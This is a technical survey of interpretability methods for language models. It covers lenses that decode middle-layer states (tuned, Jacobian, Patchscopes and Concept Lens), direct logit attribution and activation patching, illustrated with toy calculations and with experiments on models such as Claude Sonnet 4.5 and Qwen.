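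The main application was early exit, which stops the model at a middle layer once the prediction there looks confident enough. This only requires the maps to predict the final output well. With a target of 95% agreement with the full 24-layer model, the fitted maps saved 3.3 layers on average, compared with 1.4 for unadjusted states. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks the maps by passing each state through a bottleneck 1% as wide, which cuts a map for states of 1,600 numbers from 2.56 million parameters to 51,200.

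### Future Lens

A hidden state may also contain information about tokens beyond the next one. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J-6B predicts "New" and then "York". In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) asked whether the state at "in" already contains information about "York".

Their most accurate method inserts the state into an unrelated run of the same model, whose input is a learned prompt of ten vectors that needn't correspond to real words. At a chosen layer, the researchers replace the state at the last prompt position with the one from "in", and the later layers continue from there. They train a separate prompt for each layer so that the model's predictions match those it made in the original text.

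At some layers, the method predicted the token after next correctly more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only counts of adjacent token pairs. Accuracy for this token was highest in the middle layers, whereas accuracy for the next token was highest at the last layer. This is consistent with late layers specialising in predicting the next token.

The test made high accuracy easier to achieve by using only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, and by also giving the learned-prompt run "New" before it had to predict "York". Some of the accuracy therefore comes from what the model can infer from "New", although the pair-count baseline suggests that common pairs alone don't explain it. Accuracy rose from 26% when the model's confidence was below 30% to 95% when it was above 90%.

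### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) generalised the idea of moving a state into another prompt. The researcher runs the model on the original text and saves a hidden state, then runs it on a second prompt that contains a placeholder. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the placeholder's state with the saved one, and the model continues generating text from there. The second prompt determines what kind of information the model is likely to write out.

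To recover the next token, they used a prompt containing several random tokens, each followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. From layer 10 onwards, this method matched the model's final top token more often than the logit lens did in all four models they tested, which had 6 to 13 billion parameters. It also beat a baseline they called the tuned lens, but they had fitted that baseline by regression on hidden states, which makes it a linear shortcut plus a constant rather than the lens of Belrose and colleagues.

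Other prompts are designed to make the model describe what an inserted state represents. When Vicuna 13B processed "Diana, Princess of Wales", inserting the last word's state from layer 1 or 2 produced "Country in the United Kingdom". The state from layer 5 led to a description of the title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales, and the state from layer 6 to a description of Diana herself. The layers seem to combine "Wales" with more and more of the preceding words. But the layers after the insertion also contribute to the description, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that these layers can add information that the state didn't contain.

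Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested how serious this problem is. On six kinds of factual question, such as the currency of a country, Patchscopes answered 38% correctly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The same model answered 64% correctly when given the original text and the question, with no hidden states inserted. Correct answers to such questions therefore can't show that the method has extracted anything beyond what the text reveals.

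They then trained a Llama model on biographies of invented people and inserted its states into a copy that hadn't seen them. Patchscopes got none of the facts right. In the reverse experiment, they inserted states from a model that hadn't seen the biographies into one that had, and Patchscopes gave the correct answer 24% to 50% of the time, depending on the question. The inserted states could have identified the person, but the facts must have come from the receiving model or from guessing. Guessing could explain part of the score, since each question had at most ten possible answers and Patchscopes was counted as correct if an insertion at any layer produced the right one.

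The same model usually supplies and receives the state, so the source and the receiver contain the same knowledge. A correct description could therefore come from the state or from the layers that read it. Similarly, a correct prediction from the tuned lens could come from the state or from the translator.

### Linear probes and the choice of target

A linear probe and the tuned lens both apply an affine map to a hidden state. But the researcher chooses the labels for the probe, whereas the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output distribution.

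| Decoder | What researchers fit | Training target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | None | Scores for the next token |
| Tuned lens | An affine map for each layer | The model's final distribution | Scores for the next token |
| Linear shortcut | A matrix for each pair of layers | A later hidden state | An estimated state, which the output step can decode |
| Future Lens | A prompt for each layer | The model's distribution for a later token | Scores for later tokens |
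| Patchscopes | Usually nothing | None | A token or a piece of text |
| Linear probe | A classifier for each layer | Labels chosen by the researcher | A score for each label |

A probe can test for properties that the next token doesn't reveal, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The tuned lens can show such a property only through its effect on token scores. But researchers must choose a probe's classes in advance, so the probe can't reveal a token or concept they didn't think to include.

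Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared Patchscopes with a probe on 12 kinds of fact in GPT-J. Patchscopes did significantly better on six and significantly worse on one. On identifying companies' chief executives, Patchscopes scored 47.8% and the probe 5.0%. But the probes had little training data, with fewer than 40 examples for half of the tasks, and were scored on a single prediction. Patchscopes could insert the state at any of the model's 28 layers, and its answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the resulting texts.

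For the hidden Markov experiment, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* also trained a lens on the process's true probabilities, as one would train a probe. This second lens could have learned regularities that the models don't use, but it too worked best at early to middle layers. This agreement makes it less likely that the depth of the best predictions depends on the training target.

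## The Jacobian lens, which reads a state by its average effect on the output

A lens trained to match the final output can perform steps of the computation that the model has not yet done. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which involves no such training. It measures how a small change in a middle-layer state affects the final-layer states. Averaging this effect over many texts gives a matrix that translates the middle-layer state into the coordinates of the final layer.

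### Computing the matrix

For a given layer $\ell$, the steps are:

1. Run the model on a text and save the hidden states at every position.
2. Pick a position $t$ and calculate how the final-layer states at $t$ and at every later position $t'$ would respond to a tiny change in $h_{\ell,t}$.
3. Average the results over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each.
4. To read a state, multiply it by the average matrix, then apply the final normalisation, the unembedding matrix and the softmax.

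The response in step 2 is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final state for each unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the earlier one. In symbols,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad q^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\, N(J_\ell h_\ell)\right)$$

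If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the second formula is the logit lens. The logit lens therefore amounts to assuming that a small change in a middle state reaches the last layer unaltered.

The calculation takes one backward pass (the procedure that computes derivatives during training) for each coordinate of the hidden state, so GPT-2 Small would require 768 passes per text. Reading a state afterwards takes a single matrix multiplication.

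The working version differs slightly from the formula. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model they studied most, Gurnee and colleagues took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's states, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, note that the published code skips the first 16 positions of each text, whose states are atypical, and sums over later positions instead of averaging. If the texts are of equal length and the average counts every pair of positions equally, summing only multiplies the matrix by a constant, which RMSNorm removes.

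In the toy model, layer 3 adds $(3, 0)$ to every state. A constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian is the identity and the J-lens gives the same Paris–Rome gap as the logit lens, −1. Now suppose that layer 3 swaps the two coordinates and then adds $(2, 1)$. It still turns $(1, 2)$ into $(4, 2)$, but the Jacobian is now a swap:

$$J_2 h_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

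| Reading after layer 2 | Vector decoded | Paris–Rome gap |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (1, 2) | −1 |
| J-lens | (2, 1) | +1 |
| Ideal tuned lens | (4, 2) | +2 |
| Model's final logits | (4, 2) | +2 |

The J-lens and the tuned lens both correct for the swap, but only the tuned lens includes the constant $(2, 1)$, which contributes the other half of the final gap.

### Why a derivative differs from a regression

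The J-lens and the tuned lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but they give different readings. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic asked him to write, compares the tuned lens to a regression. A regression finds what usually appears in the last layer when a given state appears earlier, including results that later layers compute from that state. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of a change too small to set off much of that further processing.

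Suppose a state points towards France with a strength of either 0 or 2, depending on the text. A later layer adds 3 in the Paris direction whenever that strength is above 1, and the two directions are at right angles. A regression would map each unit of France to 1.5 units of Paris, so for a state with 2 units of France it would predict 3 units of Paris and rank Paris first. But at strengths of 0 and 2, a tiny change in France doesn't affect Paris. The derivative carries France through unchanged, so the J-lens ranks France first.

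Real layers respond more smoothly than this, so the derivative would include some conversion from France to Paris. Averaging over texts reduces it, since few texts ask for a country's capital. The same property is a weakness when a later layer responds strongly only once a state crosses some threshold, because the derivative on either side of the threshold will underestimate how much that state matters to the output.

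A regression can also pick up correlations between positions. If the state at one position correlates with information stored at another, a lens fitted to the output can use that correlation even when the later layers use only the other position. The derivative holds the other positions fixed, so it includes only effects that pass through the chosen state.

### Why later positions matter

The average includes later positions, so a token can score high even when the model isn't about to write it. Anthropic describes the J-lens as finding activity that makes a word more likely "at some point in the future".

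Nanda illustrates this with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Earlier studies of factual recall suggest that the model retrieves several facts at "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before it reaches the words that determine which one is relevant. "Basketball" is an unlikely next word after "Jordan", but the retrieved fact makes it more likely a few words later. Derivatives of the outputs at later positions with respect to the state at "Jordan" can detect that influence.

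How much the later positions add is disputed. Gurnee and colleagues also tested versions of the lens restricted to the current position or to later ones, and they describe performance across their design choices as fairly consistent. Nanda interprets the same comparison as showing that the current-position version is only slightly better than the logit lens, and that later positions explain most of the J-lens's advantage. He adds that the tests may understate what the current-position version can do in earlier layers, because an intermediate concept often remains readable in late layers, where the logit lens also works. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, a later analysis by Yan and colleagues found that the J-lens's average effect is concentrated on few positions and at short distances, often only a few tokens ahead.

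A token that the J-lens ranks highly may never appear in the text. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. In the last few layers, it instead ranked first the rest of "crookedly", which the model wrote next.

### What a J-lens reading says about a logit gap

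With RMSNorm, its gain merged into the token directions and no added constants, the gap between two tokens under the J-lens is

$$\Delta^{J}_{a,b} = \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot J_\ell h_\ell}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

where $r$ is the root mean square. The sign of this gap shows which of the two tokens the state favours on average. It doesn't show which token the model favours on this prompt, because the lens leaves out constant updates, uses average derivatives and includes positions further on in the text.

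The two gaps can still be closely related when a model is about to name its choice. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as a sport, and applied the J-lens just before the answer. The lens and the final logits typically ranked the candidate answers in a similar order, more so in later layers. This setup favours agreement, though, because the word the state disposes the model to say is also the next word.

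To find out what would change the gap on one particular prompt, a researcher can calculate its gradient,

$$g = \frac{\partial \Delta_{a,b}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Adding a small vector $s$ to the state changes the final gap by about $g \cdot s$. In the toy model with the coordinate swap, the Paris–Rome gradient is $(-1, 1)$, so adding 0.1 to the second coordinate raises the final gap by 0.1. If layer 3 makes the swap on only nine prompts out of ten, the average Jacobian gives a direction of $(-0.8, 0.8)$ for the Paris–Rome gap, so the lens still reads a high first coordinate as favouring Rome. On the tenth prompt, however, the gradient is $(1, -1)$, so raising that coordinate favours Paris.

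Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because the Jacobian for a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to express a concept with its use of that concept in the particular text. The average is therefore better for identifying what a state represents, while the gradient is better for predicting how a small edit would change one output.

Even a prompt's own Jacobian usually doesn't reproduce its logits when multiplied by the state. A comment under Nanda's review points out that the Jacobian for an input does reconstruct the output exactly in networks with no added constants and only linear layers and ReLUs, which replace negative numbers with zero. The commenter obtained a similar result for Qwen 3 14B and Gemma 3 12B by treating certain nonlinear parts as fixed when taking derivatives. This method produces a separate set of matrices for every prompt, so they can't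 serve as a general dictionary of token directions.

### Comparison with the logit and tuned lenses

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required a known intermediate concept, a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompts involved two-step factual recall, arithmetic, translation, loose associations, rhyming poetry or misspelt words. They checked whether the intermediate concept was among each lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer and combined the results over a range of $k$.

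The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual recall and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens did worse than both, and it recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the researchers read a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens that predicts the next token was unlikely to show the concept.

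Individual readings show the tuned lens skipping intermediate steps. To answer one prompt with "red", the model first had to identify Mars. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in earlier ones. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onwards. "Mars" sometimes appeared lower in its list, but a researcher who looked only at the top token would have missed it.

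This is direct evidence for the objection that a lens trained on the output can fill in later steps. For the next token, however, the tuned lens matched the model's final distribution best at every depth, and the J-lens matched it less well than the logit lens through most of the network. The J-lens is therefore a poor choice for forecasting the final logits.

In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its constant vector. When the researchers removed that vector, the two lenses gave nearly the same readings. Their conclusion that the tuned lens does not use its input at these depths overstates the result. The lens added the same shift for every text, but it still decoded each state, much as the logit lens does.

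To test whether the model uses the directions each lens finds, the researchers removed each lens's direction for the intermediate concept from the hidden state. On factual recall, removing the J-lens direction changed the output distribution, measured by KL divergence, roughly twice as much as removing the direction found by either of the other lenses.

### Swapping intermediate concepts

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, $v_t = J_\ell^\top w_t$, leaving aside the gain in the final normalisation. To exchange one concept for another, Gurnee and colleagues placed the two vectors side by side in a matrix $V$, worked out how much of each the hidden state contained, and swapped the amounts:

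$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V\left(\sigma(c) - c\right)$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which gives the two amounts $c$, and $\sigma$ swaps them. The part of the state at right angles to both vectors stays the same. In the toy model, swapping the Paris and Rome coordinates after layer 2 turns $(1, 2)$ into $(2, 1)$. The final state becomes $(3, 3)$, and the gap falls from 2 to 0. It doesn't reverse, because the constant that layer 3 adds still favours Paris.

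One prompt read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens showed "spider" in middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed two steps of recall, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

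A swap could work without the model using the intermediate concept. If the vector for "ant" partly contained the answer 6, adding it would push the model towards that answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers and compared the depths at which each kind of swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier. If it had worked only by adding the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

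They also tested whether the J-lens captures the part of a representation that affects the model's answers. For 90 prompts, they estimated the direction of each intermediate concept without the lens, by averaging the hidden states from other prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors, which accounted for about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-lens part gave the expected answer in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also kept the J-lens part fixed in later layers, swapping the remainder gave the expected answer in only 6%. The J-lens part therefore has most of the influence on these answers, even though it is a small part of how the model represents the concept.

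Whether a swap works depends heavily on the type of concept. In another experiment, the researchers swapped items such as countries or numbers in prompts that asked different questions about them. Swapping France for China could change the capital, language and continent that the model named. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers differently, or that its working representation of a number may not match the vector for that number's token.

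Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can show a concept that the model isn't using for its task. When the model read Spanish passages, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language, name an author who wrote in it, continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state changed the language it named, and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence.

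### Where in the model the readings are informative

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Gurnee and colleagues place its useful range between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In that range, the same concepts tend to stay near the top of the list from one position to the next. In the last few layers, concepts persist less across positions, and the readings become predictions of the next token.

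Early readings might be uninformative because the states contain no concepts the model could put into words, or because the average Jacobian fails to translate those concepts. To look for a change that didn't depend on the lens, the researchers blended the embeddings of two countries and inserted the result into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". As they changed the proportions, the state in early layers moved gradually from one country to the other. From about 38% depth, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other. The model seems to change at this depth, but earlier layers could still contain readable content that the J-lens misses.

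A more detailed check used the arithmetic prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", for which the top J-lens reading in Opus 4.5 was first 21, then 42, then 49. The researchers then changed each value with vectors estimated from average hidden states, again without using the lens. Changing 21 worked at around 71% depth and changing 42 at around 79%, in line with the lens, while changing 49 worked only in the last few layers. Nanda considers this agreement with an independent method strong evidence that the readings correspond to real steps.

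### Replications and differences between models

The J-lens needs little text to fit, which makes it practical for large models. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten texts were enough for it to beat the other two lenses on Sonnet 4.5. Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, later fitted one to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 texts of 128 tokens. In a rougher trial, they fitted one to a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model in about an hour, using four texts and eight GPUs.

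The results on Qwen 3.6 27B were mixed:

- On translation, both the readings and the swaps replicated, and the test with misspelt words did too.
- On associations, the scores were poor, but Nanda counts this as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked much higher than others.
- On factual recall, swapping the intermediate concept had some effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
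- Poetry and arithmetic failed to replicate, which Nanda attributes to possible errors in the experiment or to the weaker model.

The factual recall result matters most because it leaves open an explanation that Gurnee and colleagues' depth comparison had counted against. To complete "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model might combine a general direction for things French with one for capital cities, without first identifying France. Swapping France for another country would then change the answer directly. Nanda thinks the facts Qwen could recall were too easy, and that their intermediates and answers were related in this way. That is plausible, but it means the experiment provides little support for intermediate steps in Qwen.

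Nanda still finds the original paper's main claims persuasive. He recommends using the J-lens to generate hypotheses about a model's behaviour, but expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He also expects its errors to matter more when researchers edit hidden states than when they read them, because every edit adds the error in the J-lens vector to the state.

An informal replication on GPT-2 small and medium was less favourable to the J-lens. The logit lens ranked the model's own next token higher than the J-lens did at all 11 layers of the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger. This agrees with Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the J-lens predicts the next token poorly, so it doesn't contradict their claim about intermediate concepts. The J-lens also did worse on tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to reconcile with its purpose. Larger GPT-2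 models or a test with known intermediate steps might give different results. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2, which leaves less room for improvement.

The model's vocabulary also affects what the J-lens can show. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what meaning"). Nanda's team found that a few of these tokens ranked highly after puns, crossword clues and lines of poetry whose genre was unclear. Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. These results are preliminary, and the team chose prompts where the tokens were prominent. Another model could represent the same idea but have no single token for "what does this mean", and the J-lens would then be unable to identify it.

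Ayonrinde and Lindsey calculate the matrix differently in their J++-lens. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that they sort hidden states into eight clusters, average the Jacobians within each cluster and combine the averages, using weights chosen so that the lens recovers known intermediate steps. Success on similar tasks is therefore weaker evidence for the J++-lens than for the original lens, whose matrix is calculated without labelled examples.

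### Concepts longer than one token

The J-lens has one vector for each token, so it can show "black" when the concept is "black hole", but not the whole phrase. Gurnee and colleagues proposed a template lens, which uses the average hidden state just before the model would write a given word or phrase. It can represent longer concepts, but it needs a list of them in advance and sometimes skips intermediate steps and shows the answer, as the tuned lens does.

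Gong, Huang and Wang avoid the fixed list with the Concept Lens, which they describe in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026). They take highly ranked tokens from the J-lens as possible first tokens, give them to the model with the original prompt, and have it complete them into candidate concepts. They then put each candidate into a fixed prompt that ends with a neutral sentence about Paris. To get a vector for the candidate, they take the hidden states over that sentence and subtract what is common to all candidates. They compare this vector with the state they want to read and rank the candidate alongside ordinary tokens.

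They tested it on 2,400 prompts, such as a description of a black hole's boundary, that each implied a concept of several tokens without stating it. They ran the test with both the J-lens and the R-lens, a variant by Nanda's team that aims to improve readings in early layers. The method succeeded if the concept ranked in the top ten at any layer in a middle range.

| Model | Concept proposed, J-lens | Top ten, J-lens | Top ten, R-lens | Top ten, template lens |
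|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.2% | 44.3% | 61.9% | 19.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.4% | 37.4% | 52.6% | 22.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.6% | 31.5% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 30.1% | 23.1% | 40.3% | 21.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.4% | 46.5% | 61.8% | 23.5% |

Results were weakest on Qwen 3.6 27B, the model in Nanda's replication, and best on the two Llama models. The main difficulty with the J-lens was finding the right candidate. When the researchers added the right candidate to the list themselves, it reached the top ten in 80% to 99% of cases.

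The model is given the original prompt when it proposes candidates, so it could infer the concept from the text instead of the hidden state. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time. The ranking step is a better test of the state, because when Gong and colleagues kept the candidates fixed and replaced only the hidden state, the ranking shifted towards the concept that matched the new state. Swapping concepts in the hidden state with the J-lens also brought the expected new answer into the model's top ten in 28% to 60% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions.

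### Lenses from Taylor series

The J-lens keeps only the first-order effect of a state. A Taylor series approximates a function in a similar way, starting from its value at a known point and adding terms based on its derivatives there. Jet expansions, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, derive lenses from Taylor series cut off after a chosen number of terms.

Take $f(h) = W_U N(h)$ as the model's output step, and let $u$ be everything that later layers add to the state $h_\ell$. The first two terms are

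$$f(h_\ell + u) \approx f(h_\ell) + f'(h_\ell)\, u$$

where $f'$ is the Jacobian of the output step. The first term alone is the logit lens. The second estimates the effect of the later updates, using the updates from this particular prompt. The J-lens instead applies a first-order approximation to the later layers themselves, with derivatives averaged over many texts, and it drops the constant part.

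Adding a term doesn't guarantee an accurate result. In the original toy model with RMSNorm, the Paris–Rome gap after layer 2 is −0.63 under the logit lens, and the final gap is +0.63. Including the second term gives +1.64, which has the correct sign but is about 1 too high, because layer 3's update of $(3, 0)$ is too large for a straight-line approximation of the normalisation.

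## Tracing the final logit gap back to layers and components

The lenses convert a middle-layer state into token scores. Other methods start with the model's actual logit gap and trace it back to the parts of the network that produced it. Direct logit attribution splits the gap into one part per component, while activation patching changes a component and measures how far the gap moves.

### Direct logit attribution

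The last hidden state is the sum of the starting vector and everything the layers added to it, so its dot product with any direction is a sum too. Take a model with RMSNorm, merge its gain into the token directions, and leave out added constants. If $u_c$ is the vector that component $c$ wrote at the last position, and $r_L$ is the root mean square of the last hidden state, then

$$\Delta_{a,b} = \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot h_L}{r_L} = \sum_c \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot u_c}{r_L}$$

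Each term in the sum is one component's direct logit attribution. The components are the starting vector and either whole layers or smaller parts, since a layer's attention output is the sum of its heads' outputs and its feed-forward output is the sum of its neurons' contributions. LayerNorm allows the logit gap to be split in the same way.

The terms add up exactly to the final gap because they all have the same divisor, $r_L$. But $r_L$ depends on every component, so the split is valid only with $r_L$ fixed at its value in this run.

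Heimersheim and Nanda argue that this additivity makes the logit gap a natural unit for measuring a component's effect. Suppose a head subtracts 1 from the logit of any name that has appeared twice. In the indirect-object task, it adds 1 to the gap in favour of the right name whatever the other components do, but its effect on the right name's probability depends on all of them. They note that the argument fails for a component whose output depends on the gap produced by earlier components.

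In the toy model without normalisation, the three writes are $(-1, 2)$, $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, where the first includes the starting vector. Their dot products with the Paris–Rome direction, $(1, -1)$, are −3, +2 and +3, which add up to the final gap of 2. These contributions depend on which token Paris is compared with. Against France, they are −4, +4 and +6.

RMSNorm divides every contribution by the final scale, 3.16. The table compares these contributions with the logit lens gap at each layer, computed by normalising that layer's state by its own scale.

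| Paris–Rome gap | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, no normalisation | −3 | +2 | +3 | 2 |
| Attribution, final scale of 3.16 | −0.95 | +0.63 | +0.95 | 0.63 |
| Layerwise gap, each layer's own scale | −1.90 | −0.63 | +0.63 | – |
| Change in layerwise gap | −1.90 | +1.26 | +1.26 | 0.63 |

The second and fourth rows both add up to the final gap, so a correct total doesn't show which split is right. A rise in the layerwise gap differs from the layer's contribution to the final gap because the lens divides each state by its own scale. After layers 1 and 2 that scale is 1.58, half the final one, so everything in those states gets twice its final weight.

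Neither row shows in general how the gap would change without a layer. If layer 3 wrote nothing, the last state would be $(1, 2)$ and the gap would fall by 1.26. This is more than the 0.95 that attribution assigns to the layer, because the scale would also fall. If layer 2 wrote nothing and layer 3 still added $(3, 0)$, the last state would be $(2, 2)$ and the gap would fall by 0.63. To find out what a real model would do without a layer, researchers have to change the model while it runs.

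### Activation patching

Patching compares two prompts that have different answers, such as Zhang and Nanda's "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the first prompt, and the researcher saves the outputs of its components.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the second prompt.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the second prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's output with the saved one and lets the remaining layers continue from there.

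With the logit gap as the measure, the result is the share of the lost gap that the patch restores:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A value of 1 means the patch restored the whole clean gap, and 0 means it didn't change the gap. The value is negative for a component that works against the clean answer.

In the toy model without normalisation, let the Eiffel Tower prompt be the clean one and a Colosseum prompt the corrupted one. Suppose that on the Colosseum prompt, layers 1 to 3 write $(-1, 2)$, $(0, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$. The last state is then $(1, 4)$, so the model outputs Rome and the Paris–Rome gap is −3. Layer 3 now responds to its input, adding $(3, 0)$ to a state of $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 0)$ to a state of $(-1, 4)$.

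| Layer | Attribution, clean run | Attribution, corrupted run | Restored with other writes fixed | Restored when later layers respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +2 | −2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 3 | +3 | +2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Attribution in the clean run ranks layer 3 first, but patching ranks it far behind layer 2. Layer 3 pushes towards Paris on both prompts, so most of its contribution does not depend on which landmark the prompt mentions. Patching layer 2 supplies the information that distinguishes the landmarks, and layer 3's output then changes in response.

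What patching finds depends on the choice of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that handle the politician's identity, but not those that detect a political leader or signal that the answer is a country, because those do the same thing on both prompts.

Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, can give a different result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the head's output has no effect, because "Peace" is still missing. Corrupting the head's output in the clean run breaks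 the completion. Restoring an output tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary.

An unchanged output doesn't show that the relevant information is elsewhere, although *PatchLens*, which adapts these techniques for non-experts, draws that conclusion. In the Nobel example, the head carries relevant information but needs a second input to have any effect. The opposite problem occurs when either of two components is enough to produce the answer. Corrupting one then changes nothing, although restoring either in a corrupted run brings back the answer.

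### How the measure and the corruption affect the result

Measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer, as Zhang and Nanda found in the indirect-object task. When they repeated the test with a corrupted prompt that replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the average probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005. Measuring probability then missed both of the known heads that work against the right name, while measuring the logit gap still detected such heads.

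The measure also affects where a computation seems to happen. In a test of factual recall, Zhang and Nanda patched the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time, on 145 pairs of prompts. The total effect at the subject's last token was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit gap. A researcher using probability would conclude that the model processes the fact mainly at the last subject token, but the logit gap gives much weaker evidence for this.

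The disagreement alone doesn't show which measure is right, though the gap's additivity is a reason to prefer it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out a weakness of log-probabilities, which barely rise once the right answer dominates, even if the logit gap keeps growing.

Random damage tends to improve the logit gap, which is a particular problem in patching because the corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer already. KL divergence covers every token and penalises any departure from the clean distribution, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task.

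The way researchers corrupt the prompt can affect the results as much as the choice of measure. One common method adds random noise to the vectors of the key words instead of replacing the words. In Zhang and Nanda's factual-recall test, noise produced a clear peak of importance in early-middle layers, two to five times as high as the peak with word replacement.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms, and the indirect-object task gives some evidence for this. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the right name to the output put an average of 58% of their attention on it. With noise, they put 26% on the right name and 21% on the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the full logit gap after word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend word replacement whenever suitable words exist.

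Even with word replacement, the components that patching finds depend on which word is replaced. When the researchers changed only the second mention of the subject, they detected one of the three name-copying heads. When they changed the first mention of both names, almost every version of the method detected all three. Failing to find a component is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use it for the task. The tests covered only models of up to six billion parameters and patches from clean runs into corrupted ones.

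### Direct and total effects

The last two columns of the patching table measure a component's total effect and direct effect, which *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines using tools from causal inference. The total effect is the change in the model's output when researchers replace what the component writes and let everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when they make the same replacement but reset every other component to its original output.

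With the normalisation scale fixed, the direct effect of replacing $u_c$ with $\tilde{u}_c$ on the logit gap is

$$\text{DE} = \frac{(w_a - w_b)\cdot(\tilde{u}_c - u_c)}{r_L}$$

The direct effect of replacing a component's output is its new attribution minus its old one. If the replacement is a vector of zeros, the direct effect is the original attribution with the sign reversed. Direct logit attribution therefore measures direct effects and leaves out a component's effects through later layers. It also gives no score to components at earlier token positions, which can affect the prediction only through an attention head that carries their information to the last position.

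Direct effects sum to the final logit gap, apart from normalisation, but total effects don't. In the patching table, the direct shares of layers 2 and 3 sum to 1, while their total shares sum to 1.2 because layer 3's adjustment counts towards both layers' totals.

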